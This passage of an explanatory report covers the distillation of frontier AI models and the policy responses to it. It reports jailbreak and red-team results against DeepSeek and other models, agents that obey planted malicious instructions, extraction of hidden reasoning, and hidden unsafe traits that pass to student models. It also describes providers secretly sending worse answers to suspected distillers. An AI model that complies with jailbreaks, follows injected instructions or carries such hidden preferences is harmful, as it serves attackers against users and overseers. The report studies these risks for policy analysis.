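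Developers can limit the damage. When Budathoki and colleagues trained students without the special markers that normally separate a user's words from the model's, Qwen stayed at 18% and Gemma rose only to 19%, though Llama still reached 30%. But these students were less useful than those trained with the markers, so a developer that cares mainly about performance might keep the markers.

### What tests of Chinese models show

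In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek's R1, and all 50 worked (Fortune, 2025). The success rate was 26% for OpenAI's o1 and between 36% and 96% for the other models, according to SecurityWeek, so at least one other model did almost as badly as R1. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's training methods, including distillation, might have weakened R1's safeguards, but ITPro pointed out that there was no direct evidence for this.

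CAISI found a wider gap that September. With a common jailbreak, an updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the report as proof that "American AI dominates", while CAISI acknowledged methodological limitations, according to MeriTalk. Minor flaws seem unlikely to explain a gap that large. Open release doesn't explain it either, because the American models included gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download.

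*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) reported that a later DeepSeek model, V4 Pro, refused every harmful request made directly but complied with 98% to 100% of requests when jailbreaks were used. One of the jailbreaks had circulated on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model and still worked unchanged. DeepSeek had evidently given V4 Pro some safety training but had not fixed a publicly known weakness, which looks more like a lack of effort than a side effect of distillation.

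Safeguards on models from two other accused companies had mixed results that summer. Moonshot's K3 attempted the hacking tasks that AISI and CAISI set, and its safeguards did not stop it. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models, though many more than the American ones. US agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai of distillation, so distillation alone does not explain why their safeguards differ, unless the companies relied on it to very different degrees.

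The comparison with American models has another weakness. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the American models' safeguards with external classifiers running and the Chinese models' without any. That reflects how people would use them, since anyone who hosts an open-weight model can leave filters out. But because the test compares a model and its filters with a model alone, it is weak evidence of what distillation did to either. Anzen Research audited K3 with and without a hosting provider's filter, and similarly warns that some of its refusal figures measure the provider's behaviour as well as the model's.

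A developer can also train a student model to behave in ways that an American teacher normally would not. In Chinese, answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party talking points that CAISI tested, compared with 7% in English. This probably came from Moonshot's training choices or the Chinese text it used. An American model might still have contributed to this kind of behaviour, since Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write censorship-safe answers.

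These tests support the claim that the accused companies' models have weaker safeguards than American ones. They do not show that distillation is the cause, because none compares a Chinese model with a version trained without the copied answers. Evidence on the cause is scarce partly because researchers who evaluate distilled models usually ignore safety and check only whether abilities carry over, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out.

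The cause matters less for recall than for the argument between Washington and Beijing, because Anthropic cannot patch a model distilled from Claude in either case. Once that model's weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards its developer added, which is why CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse these models.

### Can a student learn what its teacher refuses to show?

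A student model gets most of its new abilities from the kinds of answers it trained on. According to Kratsios's memo, distilled models match the originals only on select benchmarks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro fits that description. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, it was about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of them private, it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026). But tuning a model to well-known tests would produce the same pattern, so the result is weak evidence of distillation.

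K3 may be weak at hacking because Claude's classifiers kept hacking help out of the answers Moonshot collected. K3 failed to run its own code on a target in any of the 41 tasks. But in one of ten attempts, it completed an entire simulated attack on a company network, which AISI and CAISI estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Refusals cannot fully separate dangerous abilities from ordinary ones, because the two overlap. A model that gets better at programming and using tools will probably also get better at hacking, and a model that learns more chemistry may become more useful to someone making a weapon.

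Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for chemical weapons in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*. They fine-tuned open models on harmless answers from closed models whose safeguards were working. In the main experiment, this closed about 40% of the gap between the open model's original score and the closed model's score with its safeguards bypassed. For example, an open model that originally scored 20 would rise to about 40 if the unrestricted closed model scored 70.

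The safeguards still helped, because training directly on harmful material worked better than training on the outputs they allowed. But the effect of those outputs grew with the closed model's ability, so as its models improve, a developer cannot assume that the same safeguards will withhold as much.

The study covered only one field and eight tasks, and the two models in the main experiment, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024. Another AI model did most of the grading, although its preferences matched human specialists' 88% of the time on the answers they checked. The researchers judged written instructions, and in this field a single mistake can make a whole procedure useless. Closing 40% of the gap in scores therefore does not mean that a user would succeed 40% as often. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, which has an interest in portraying distillation as dangerous,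 but the result also makes its own safeguards look weak.

### Traits hidden in harmless data

A student model can sometimes acquire a trait that is not visible in its teacher's answers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect, which they called subliminal learning. Cloud's team told a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats when asked about its favourite animal.

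The researchers found that the student largely had to share a base model with the teacher to pick up its fondness for cats from the numbers it generated. They argue that when two models start from the same weights, training one to reproduce the other's outputs also tends to push its weights in the direction the other's have moved, so the student can learn the fondness along with the numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that an unrelated model links numbers and animals differently, so the same numbers would not make it favor cats.

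Later experiments suggest that a shared base model makes a large difference but is not necessary for a trait to transfer. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained on a million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student named them in only a few percent, but it had never done so before training.

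Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students had a stronger preference afterward than any student in the comparison group, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When their architectures differed, only 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

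Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappears when they retrain all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less computing power and trains only a small set of added weights. They also report that it mostly disappears if the student's instructions change between training and testing. Tang and colleagues got the effect when retraining all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

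Abilities can pass in this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers taught a Qwen model to count letters, had it answer general instructions, and trained a copy of the original Qwen model (the student) on the answers. In the strongest version of the experiment, the student's accuracy at counting letters rose from about 27% to 60%. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron did not improve. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that an agent inherited its teacher's preference for an unsafe action even though researchers had removed the telltale words and kept only safe-looking examples.

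Moonshot and DeepSeek build their own base models, so their models should pick up few hidden traits from Claude. The risk is greater for a company that distils its own models, and would be for a thief who fine-tuned stolen weights on the original model's answers.

### The copies compared

A stolen model needs the same hardware as the original. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of K3 would fill the memory of at least 35 chips like the A100. A distilled model can be much smaller than the original. The smallest model distilled from R1 has 1.5 billion parameters, which take up about 3 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a laptop.

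But a company that wants a leading model will build a large one, as Moonshot did with K3. The accused companies' models also aren't always cheap for what they can do. Across seven benchmarks, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability.

| Copy | Abilities kept | Safeguards | Who holds it | Cost to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
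| Stolen weights | All, including those the API blocked, unless compression damaged the copy | Classifiers and monitoring stay behind; the thief can remove refusals | Probably one government, company or criminal group | Same as the original, so dozens of data-centre chips for the largest models |
| Leaked weights | All, or slightly fewer if the leaked files are a rounded version | Same as for stolen weights, but anyone can remove the refusals and share the result | Anyone who downloads the files | Same as the original, which puts the largest models beyond most hobbyists |
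| Distilled student | Those of its own base model, plus part of what the teacher's answers covered and some related abilities | Refusals it learned from the teacher, if any, and whatever its developer adds | Its developer, or anyone if the developer publishes the weights | Depends on its size, from a laptop to dozens of data-centre chips |

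## Can distillation be prevented or punished?

A provider cannot patch or withdraw a model that a rival has trained on its answers, so its best chance is to keep the rival from collecting useful answers. This is difficult because the qualities that make an answer worth paying for also make it good training material. For example, a clear solution to a maths problem is easier for both a person and a student model to learn from.

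A provider also cannot tell from a single request whether it came from an ordinary customer or an imitator. A school, for example, might ask a model to grade essays and explain its marks. Imitators ask for such explanations too, because they reveal how a strong model judges quality and finds errors, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

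### Checking accounts and traffic

Providers therefore look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning. Many businesses might send such a prompt, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

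The US agencies' September 2026 advisory lists other warning signs, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. They include accounts that run nonstop, new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately, and sudden changes in the identifying details sent with requests. The agencies also want providers to verify customers' identities more strictly. Anthropic has done this on its sign-up routes for students, security researchers and start-ups, because resellers most often exploited those to open fraudulent accounts.

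These measures make distillation more expensive. With a cap of 100 requests a day per account, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would have required 30,000 accounts at its peak. That is an obstacle, but resellers already run nearly that many accounts and replace the banned ones. The cap would also stop many honest programmers, whose coding agents can easily send 100 requests in a day. Identity checks burden honest customers too, especially those who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

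Honest customers also vastly outnumber distillers, so even an accurate detector will flag many honest accounts. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those, or 22,500. If it wrongly flags one honest account in a thousand, it will also flag about 10,000 honest accounts. If it wrongly flags one in a hundred, it will flag about 100,000, and more than four out of five flagged accounts will be honest.

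Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless consider analysing many requests together the most promising direction for research. They infer from what providers have published that such systems mostly recognise distillation after the fact. To work in real time, a system would have to link requests from accounts in different places before the imitator had collected enough answers. Such a real-time system would also help against other misuse that takes many requests, such as automated searches for jailbreaks.

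### Why purchased conversations get past account controls

Account controls assume that the distiller has to send the requests. A developer that buys saved conversations from a reseller does not.

Traffic analysis cannot detect distillation that is planned only after the queries are sent. For example, a programmer in Shanghai might pay a reseller for access to Claude and spend an afternoon using it to fix a payment system. The requests would be varied, with a break for lunch, because they came from a person working on a real problem. A month later, the reseller could sell a copy of the exchange to an AI company that then decides to train a model on it. Anthropic could still have banned the reseller's account for breaking its rules on regional access.

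A network of 20,000 accounts, each handling 50 requests a day, would gather 800,000 conversations in less than a day. DeepSeek used that many examples to distil R1. Many of the conversations would be useless for training, but they would also include the problems people actually bring to a model and the corrections they make when it gets something wrong, which an imitator cannot easily invent.

Customers with legitimate accounts can also save and sell their conversations. A provider can forbid this, but it cannot technically stop someone from copying text off a screen. At most, it can give all customers, or only those it suspects, text that is less useful for training.

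### Hiding the reasoning

The most common way of doing this, used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, is to hide the model's chain of thought and show customers a summary. Earlier experiments supported the approach, since student models learned far more mathematics from worked reasoning than from bare answers.

Javaheri and colleagues found that summaries protect much less than those experiments suggest, because the experiments stopped too early. Researchers usually test a student right after training it on the teacher's answers, but a company building a competitive model would then train the student further with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues report that every earlier academic test they knew of left out that stage, as did Anthropic's test in its August 2026 risk report.

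The extra stage matters because distillation widens the range of problems that a student can solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then makes those occasional successes reliable. Poor training material may leave a student with a low score but still give it enough occasional successes for reinforcement learning to build on.

The researchers tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 as teachers. They trained small students using only the summaries and answers that any customer receives. After reinforcement learning, these students did about as well as students trained on the full hidden reasoning of the Claude and GPT models. The researchers had no full reasoning from Gemini for comparison. The students had at most 3 billion parameters and the tests covered only mathematics, so the result may not hold for a leading model or for long programming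 tasks. The researchers told all three companies before publishing.

Hiding a model's reasoning can also fail. In October 2026, researchers reported a flaw in how OpenAI handled hidden reasoning that could expose text customers were not supposed to see.

A provider could reveal less by shortening the summaries or leaving steps out of the answers. But a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the steps, and customers who cannot follow a model's reasoning are less able to catch its mistakes. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any company would accept these drawbacks while its competitors offered fuller answers. They make an exception for narrow, dangerous subjects. Few customers lose much when Fable 5 refuses advanced hacking requests, and those refusals reportedly frustrated one attempt to distil its hacking abilities.

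Summaries can also keep a model from revealing passwords and access keys that appear in its private reasoning, so providers would have reason to continue using summaries even if these did nothing against distillation.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

Other techniques are meant to prove afterwards that copying took place. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding word determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" and which is "red" at each step, and the model slightly favours green words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check for it by counting the green words.

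In 1,000 words of ordinary text, about 500 will be green, give or take 16. If 600 are green, chance is an extremely unlikely explanation. A student model trained on text with so many green words may pick up a weaker preference for them. If 51% of the student's words were green, one page would be too little to detect the preference, but about 60,000 words would be strong evidence of it. An investigator can generate that much text from an open-weight model in minutes.

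A faint pattern does little harm to honest users but is easier to remove. Javaheri and colleagues point out that watermarks often disappear when somebody rephrases the text, and a company preparing training data may rephrase it for other reasons. Fingerprints work similarly but identify a particular model or copy of it, so its owner can trace a leak. Researchers have designed some fingerprints to survive distillation.

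A clear match would show that a student model had learned from Claude's text, but not whether its developer had found that text on the web. A provider could link the training data to particular accounts by giving each account a slightly different pattern, but this would not identify who bought the conversations from those accounts.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder trick that Anthropic had put into use. Leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the company's servers could insert descriptions of invented tools into a session. A rival that recorded those sessions would train its own model on tools that do not exist.

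### Choosing words that make a bad teacher

A more ambitious approach is to try to produce answers that satisfy a customer but harm any model trained on them. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known version.

When the teacher picks a token, antidistillation sampling takes into account not only the token's usual probability but also how much damage it would do to a student. The provider doesn't know which student a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy, as a stand-in. The server then draws each token with a probability proportional to

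p^(1/τ) × exp(λ × harm)

where p is the teacher's probability for the token, τ is the temperature, and λ determines how heavily the harm counts. If λ is zero, the model behaves as usual.

To measure the harm directly, the provider would have to train the proxy on every possible token and test it again each time, which would take far too long. Savani and colleagues use a shortcut. Before serving any customers, they calculate which small change to the proxy's weights would do most to worsen its results on a set of problems, and save a second copy with that change. Both copies then assign a probability to every candidate token:

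harm ≈ [ln p(worsened proxy) − ln p(original proxy)] / ε

Here ε sets the size of the change. If the worsened copy of the proxy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would push the proxy towards the worsened copy, so the token counts as harmful.

Suppose three tokens could come next in a solution, and the teacher assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1. If λ × harm is −0.5 for the first token, 0 for the second and 1 for the third, the adjusted probabilities are about 0.47, 0.22 and 0.30. The third token is now three times as likely. It is still a possible choice under the teacher's original probabilities, but more often than not it is a worse one, and the customer also receives it.

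In the tests, a 7-billion-parameter teacher could still solve 70% of the problems when a student trained on its answers performed worse than it would have without distillation. Making the teacher's choices more random, a simpler method, had this effect only when the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. The proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model, so the provider apparently does not need to guess the rival's design.

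But 70% is a poor result for the customer. Libon and colleagues put the drop in accuracy at about 20% for the teacher and about 40% for the student. The provider also has to run two copies of the proxy alongside the teacher for every token. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that the method can produce visibly strange text, including reasoning that switches languages partway through answering an English question. It proposes instead training a small add-on for the teacher, which produces cleaner text and needs no proxy while the model is running. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of the reasoning, so that the imitator is less likely to notice.

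### What happens when the imitator adapts

Savani and colleagues assumed an imitator who asks each question once and trains on whatever answer it gets. Libon and colleagues argue that judging whether a defence works requires specifying what the attacker can do. They describe an attacker by how many requests it can send, how many different questions it has, and what kinds of control and information the API offers.

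They then gave the imitator modest advantages. Processing the collected text before training, which requires no extra requests, recovered a good part of the student's lost accuracy, and sending more requests recovered more. When the API also offered a feature that some providers have and others have removed, the defence lost nearly all its effect at every setting that left the teacher reasonably useful.

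Their case for allowing extra requests is strong. A defence that makes the teacher model wrong more often forces honest customers to ask again, so the more a provider degrades its answers, the more repeated questions it has to permit. The imitator can then repeat its questions too.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) also found antidistillation sampling much less effective against a student that adapted to it, in this case by giving more weight to the answers it could learn most from. Javaheri and colleagues added reinforcement learning to the students' training and tested the method at settings that reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. At the two milder settings, the students almost caught up with one trained on unaltered answers. They did better than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, so the altered answers had still helped them. Only the harshest setting caused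 lasting damage, and no customer would pay for a teacher that had lost 86% of its performance. These were very small models, with a student of half a billion parameters, but their results agree with those of the other two papers.

Simpler alterations to a teacher's answers do no better. In *DistillGuard* (March 2026), Jiang tested nine of them on one teacher and one student, both Qwen models. Some reworded the answers, some replaced a share of the answers with plausible wrong ones, and others cut the answers short or removed the working. The table compares five of the mathematics results with those for an undefended teacher.

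| Defence | Student's score on MATH-500 | Loss in the teacher's own score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | None |
| Heaviest rewording | 69.4% | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 5% of questions | 66.6% | 4% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6% | 24% |
| Answers cut off after 512 tokens | 64.4% | 13% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 84% |

Giving customers wrong answers to nearly a third of their questions lowered the imitator's score by about one point. Only removing the working from the answers made a large difference. Jiang concludes that defences of this kind are generally insufficient, and notes that his imitator was the least sophisticated one possible.

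The last row may make removing the working look both more effective against distillation and more harmful to the teacher's score than it is. That score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%, which is odd if the defence only deleted the working after the model had finished, because the final answers should have survived. If the deletion also damaged many of the answers, the student was trained on them, which would explain part of its poor result.

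In November 2026, Ngo and Chattopadhyay proposed a cheaper method that changes the style of the teacher's answers while leaving most of them correct. As the teacher writes, the provider adjusts the model's internal activity to push it towards one of four styles: thinking aloud, turning to an irrelevant problem, starting down a wrong path before correcting itself, or using dense jargon. The style changes from request to request, so the imitator has no single pattern to filter out. The method builds on Lippmann and Yang's finding that students gain a great deal from a consistent style of reasoning.

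Students trained on a mixture of the four styles lost roughly 6% to 12% of their accuracy in mathematics, and the strongest student lost the least. They lost much less on multiple-choice questions. When a capable language model rewrote the answers in a plain style, students also learned from them easily. The researchers acknowledge this and present their method as a way to raise the imitator's costs. For a company that already runs large language models, the added cost of rewriting is probably small.

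### Worse answers for suspects only

Ngo and Chattopadhyay want to spare honest customers by altering only the answers that go to suspected distillers. The US agencies recommend the same approach. According to Help Net Security, the agencies' advisory suggests that providers limit the depth of reasoning suspects receive, vary the answers or make their style inconsistent. Providers can also secretly send suspects to a less capable model and, once they have confirmed malicious distillation, secretly alter the answers.

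Secretly giving an operator worse answers has an advantage over a ban, which the operator would notice at once and evade by opening another account. If the answers are only subtly worse, the operator may spend weeks and a good deal of money collecting them before finding that the student model performs worse than expected. A careful operator can guard against this by regularly asking questions with known answers, although small changes in style would be harder to notice than wrong results.

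The approach depends on a detector that Ngo and Chattopadhyay assumed but did not build. In their simulation of an imperfect detector, the student did about as well when the defence altered up to half its training examples as when it altered none. The damage became pronounced only at 75% and above. A provider therefore has to catch most of a distiller's requests, including those spread thinly over thousands of accounts. This requires flagging accounts on weaker evidence, so the provider will also flag more honest customers.

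Customers wrongly suspected of distillation would have no way of knowing that the provider had moved them to a weaker model. A small company whose software queries a model day and night looks much like a distiller by the agencies' criteria. If the provider secretly downgrades it, the company pays full price for worse work and may blame its own engineers. If the work is medical summaries or security checks, somebody could get hurt. A customer who loses an account can at least complain or go elsewhere. A provider that sells one model and secretly supplies another might also face claims of deception under consumer law.

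Secret changes could also spoil research. Someone testing a model for dangerous abilities sends many similar requests in a short time, which again resembles distillation. If the provider degrades the answers, the tester will underestimate the model's abilities. The advisory therefore says that providers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour. This protects evaluators the company knows but does little for a graduate student with an ordinary account. If providers told everyone who claimed to be a researcher, distillers could make the same claim and be told too.

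Nobody has published a test of how often such a system would harm honest users, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay leave that question to future work. Until someone tests this, secretly degrading outputs is much easier to justify for accounts that investigators have tied to a rival than for accounts that merely look unusual.

The advisory also recommends differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to outputs to limit what they reveal. Help Net Security notes that stronger protection can make a model less accurate. Jiang considers the noise needed for generated text impractically large.

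### Contracts, copyright and trade secrets

A provider that cannot prevent distillation can try to sue the distiller. Its most direct claim is breach of contract, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. When a developer buys conversations from a reseller, only the reseller has an agreement with the provider, probably under a false name. The provider would also have to show what the breach cost it, which is hard when nobody can say how much the answers improved the rival's model. Even if the provider won, an American court's judgment would be worth little unless the rival had assets where the provider could enforce it.

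American courts may not always uphold such terms, either. In 2024, a federal judge in California dismissed claims by the social network X against Bright Data, which had copied and sold X users' public posts. The judge reasoned in part that X was trying to use a contract to create a right over other people's writing that copyright law did not give it. Other courts have enforced contracts that restrict the use of uncopyrighted material, so a court could rule either way in a distillation case.

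Copyright is a weak basis for a claim against a distiller, because US law requires a human author. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that writing a prompt is generally not enough to make someone the author of the output. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court did recognise copyright in an AI-generated picture, but it gave the copyright to the man who had written the prompts. By that reasoning, a distiller might own the rights in the answers it collects. OpenAI's terms also give customers whatever rights the company has in the outputs.

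Trade-secret law offers more protection, at least for hidden reasoning. The US statute protects valuable information from being acquired by improper means if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. It counts misrepresentation as improper, which could cover false identities, but it expressly permits reverse engineering. A chain of thought that a company withholds from all its customers might qualify as a secret, though the answers it sends to millions of them hardly would. A rival that tricked the model into revealing its chain of thought would struggle to call that ordinary use. OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot therefore seems a better basis for a lawsuit than Anthropic's much larger counts of ordinary exchanges, if OpenAI could prove who was responsible and that the attempts succeeded.

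Trade secret law also gives providers a reason to keep showing summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text, even if the summaries stop few imitators. A company that published the full reasoning could not later claim it was a trade secret.

### What Washington has done

In a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American models on an industrial scale. An Associated Press report carried by the US radio station WYSU (2026) described the memorandum as a vow to crack down. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The memorandum came shortly before a planned visit by President Trump to Beijing, where he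 hoped for economic concessions.

The State Department followed with a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and asked American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. The agencies' advisory came in September. All three documents are warnings or advice, and none makes distillation an offence or penalises a company for it.

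Sharing information is the least controversial part of the response. A campaign that uses Claude, GPT and Gemini in turn may look insignificant to each provider until the three combine what they see. The agencies want companies to exchange the network addresses, domains, resellers and timing patterns they observe, and Anthropic says it already gives such indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can share them through the forum, under a 2025 agreement to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. But if one company wrongly suspects a customer and shares that suspicion, the customer could lose good service from all of them. Companies that together dominate a market also have to be careful about agreeing on whom to serve.

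Both the industry and policy specialists have called for penalties. At a House hearing in April, Mahmood, in *Written Testimony*, urged the government to act before distillation methods escalated with help from China's security services. Anthropic also wants penalties, but in late July the Treasury was still considering sanctions.

The government may not need a new law. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, provides for sanctions on foreigners who commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. To use it against a distiller, the government would have to decide that a model's answers were trade secrets, which raises the difficulties just described. Just Security argues instead that the United States has its own interest in keeping advanced abilities away from China's military, whoever owns them. On that basis, the government could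 use its general powers over trade and finance without settling the question of intellectual property. A new law could also target specific conduct, such as using false identities to collect outputs in bulk, without penalising the ordinary distillation that American developers also practise.

The Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, which means that American companies need a licence to send it controlled goods, software or technology. Anthropic nevertheless accuses Zhipu of distilling Claude in June and July 2026. This is only a partial test of whether penalties deter distillation, because the listing was not about distillation and specialists doubt that export rules cover remote use of a model. Still, it suggests that losing legitimate access will not stop a company that already uses false accounts.

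Financial sanctions would reach further. They could stop American cloud companies from hosting a sanctioned developer's models and discourage banks and foreign customers from dealing with it. They would hurt a global company such as Alibaba more than a small laboratory with mainly Chinese customers, and would also hurt the many American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. China has threatened countermeasures. Any penalty for distillation would also depend on evidence, most of which the accusers have not yet made public.

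### Answers and weights already out

All these measures affect only future requests or future conduct. When Anthropic bans an account, the operator keeps the answers it has already received. Changing how a model writes does not alter its earlier answers either, and a rival can reuse those whenever it has a better base model to train.

In other fields, American regulators have occasionally ordered companies to delete models. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models it had built with customers' pictures without proper consent. A court or regulator could in principle order a distiller to delete both the answers it collected and the model it trained on them. Such an order works when the company is within the regulator's reach and holds the only copies. Moonshot is in Beijing, and it has published Kimi K3's weights.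 Even if it deleted all its copies, anyone who had downloaded the model could still run it.

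## How far does the difference between open and closed release hold?

An order to delete Kimi K3 could not reach everyone who has downloaded it, whereas the order to suspend Fable 5 took effect within hours. People usually cite this contrast when they argue that open models should be tested more strictly than closed ones. A developer who serves a model through an API can shut off access to it, but that makes the model's abilities unavailable only until somebody else can offer the same ones. The value of a recall therefore depends on how long that takes.

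### How much time a recall buys

Suppose a developer discovers a danger d months after releasing a closed model and shuts the model down the same day. An open-weight model with the same dangerous ability appears L months after the original release. There is also a chance p that somebody has already stolen the weights, in which case the recall fails completely. On average, the recall keeps the ability out of other people's hands for

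(L − d) × (1 − p)

months, or for no time at all if the open model appears before the developer discovers the danger. For a model released with open weights, the result is always zero.

If the developer discovers the danger after two months and the chance of theft is 10%, a recall gains 1.8 months on average when open models are four months behind, and nine months when they are a year behind. Four months is one of the recent estimates of the lag, but nobody knows the chance of theft, so the 10% is an illustration. The table shows the results for other values.

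| Danger discovered | Chance of theft | Time bought if open models are 4 months behind | Time bought if they are 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of release | 10% | 3.6 months | 10.8 months |
| After 2 months | 10% | 1.8 months | 9 months |
| After 2 months | 50% | 1 month | 5 months |
| After 5 months | 10% | None | 6.3 months |

When rivals are close behind, discovering the danger quickly matters most. If they lag by four months, discovering it one month later halves the time gained, from 1.8 months to 0.9, while doubling the chance of theft to 20% reduces the time gained by only 0.2 months. If they lag by 12 months, doubling the chance of theft reduces it by a full month, slightly more than a one-month delay in discovery does.

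Distillation shortens L. By the earlier rough estimate, rivals who lost access to American models' outputs might fall from four months behind to about a year behind, which is the difference between the table's last two columns. They would probably find substitutes, so protecting a model's outputs would gain less time than that.

L also has to be measured for the particular ability that makes the model dangerous. According to Anthropic, other companies' models could already find the flaws that the jailbroken Fable 5 found, so for that ability L was zero and the shutdown achieved nothing. For Mythos 5's stronger hacking abilities, L was probably several months.

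### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts any theft as a total failure, even if a single thief keeps the model secret and the public never gets it. Let w be the harm the thief would do as a share of the harm that would follow if everyone had the model. The time gained, weighted by harm, is then (L − d) × (1 − p × w). If the thief would do a fifth of the harm, the nine months in the example become 9.8. Nobody can measure w, and people will choose different values depending on whom they fear.

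The formula also assumes that the risk of theft ends with the recall. But a developer that shuts down a service usually keeps the weights, and a thief can still take them. If the risk is 5% a month, the chance of theft is about 10% after two months and 46% after twelve. With a 12-month lag, the recall then gains about seven months instead of nine. A developer that doesn't expect to restore the model could avoid this loss by destroying the weights.

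Abilities rarely spread all at once. Kimi K3 appeared five weeks after Fable 5's release and was close to the leading models on some tests but far behind on hacking. Weaker models may do part of the harm before an equivalent one appears, and even an equivalent one may be too large for most people to run. But if another company already sells the same ability through an API, customers can move to it on the day of the recall, though they would still be subject to that company's safeguards and monitoring.

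### The argument that closing models will not work

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued against relying on closed weights in an open letter of July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that China is good at espionage and that most technology companies are not nearly secure enough to stop it stealing their models. According to Time, he concluded that closing models off "will not work and will only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies". In his view, large companies and foreign spies would have the best models, while start-ups, universities and small businesses would go without.

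His premise about security is plausible, since RAND thought no company could reliably stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. But his conclusion follows only for people who worry mainly about those states. If theft is certain but the thief would do only a fifth of the harm that open access would cause, then with a 12-month lag and discovery after two months, a recall still prevents as much harm as eight months of open access would cause, out of a possible ten. Someone who fears criminals and terrorists more than the Chinese government therefore has good reason to want a model that can be recalled.

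Supporters of open release can argue instead that closing a model takes definite benefits away from users in return for an uncertain one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes what users gain from open weights: security teams can run a model on their own machines without depending on a few suppliers, outside researchers can check a developer's claims, and organisations with sensitive data can keep it on their premises. Users have these benefits every day, while the option of a recall is useful only if a serious danger emerges. If there is a 5% chance of that, an option that would gain nine months when needed gains less than half a month on average.

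This argument is persuasive when the possible harm is moderate. If the harm could be a pandemic, even a small chance of needing the recall may outweigh years of convenience. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework, also has a stake in the question because it publishes the weights of its models. Even so, Z.ai and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, recommend against publishing models that are too dangerous.

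### What Meta did next

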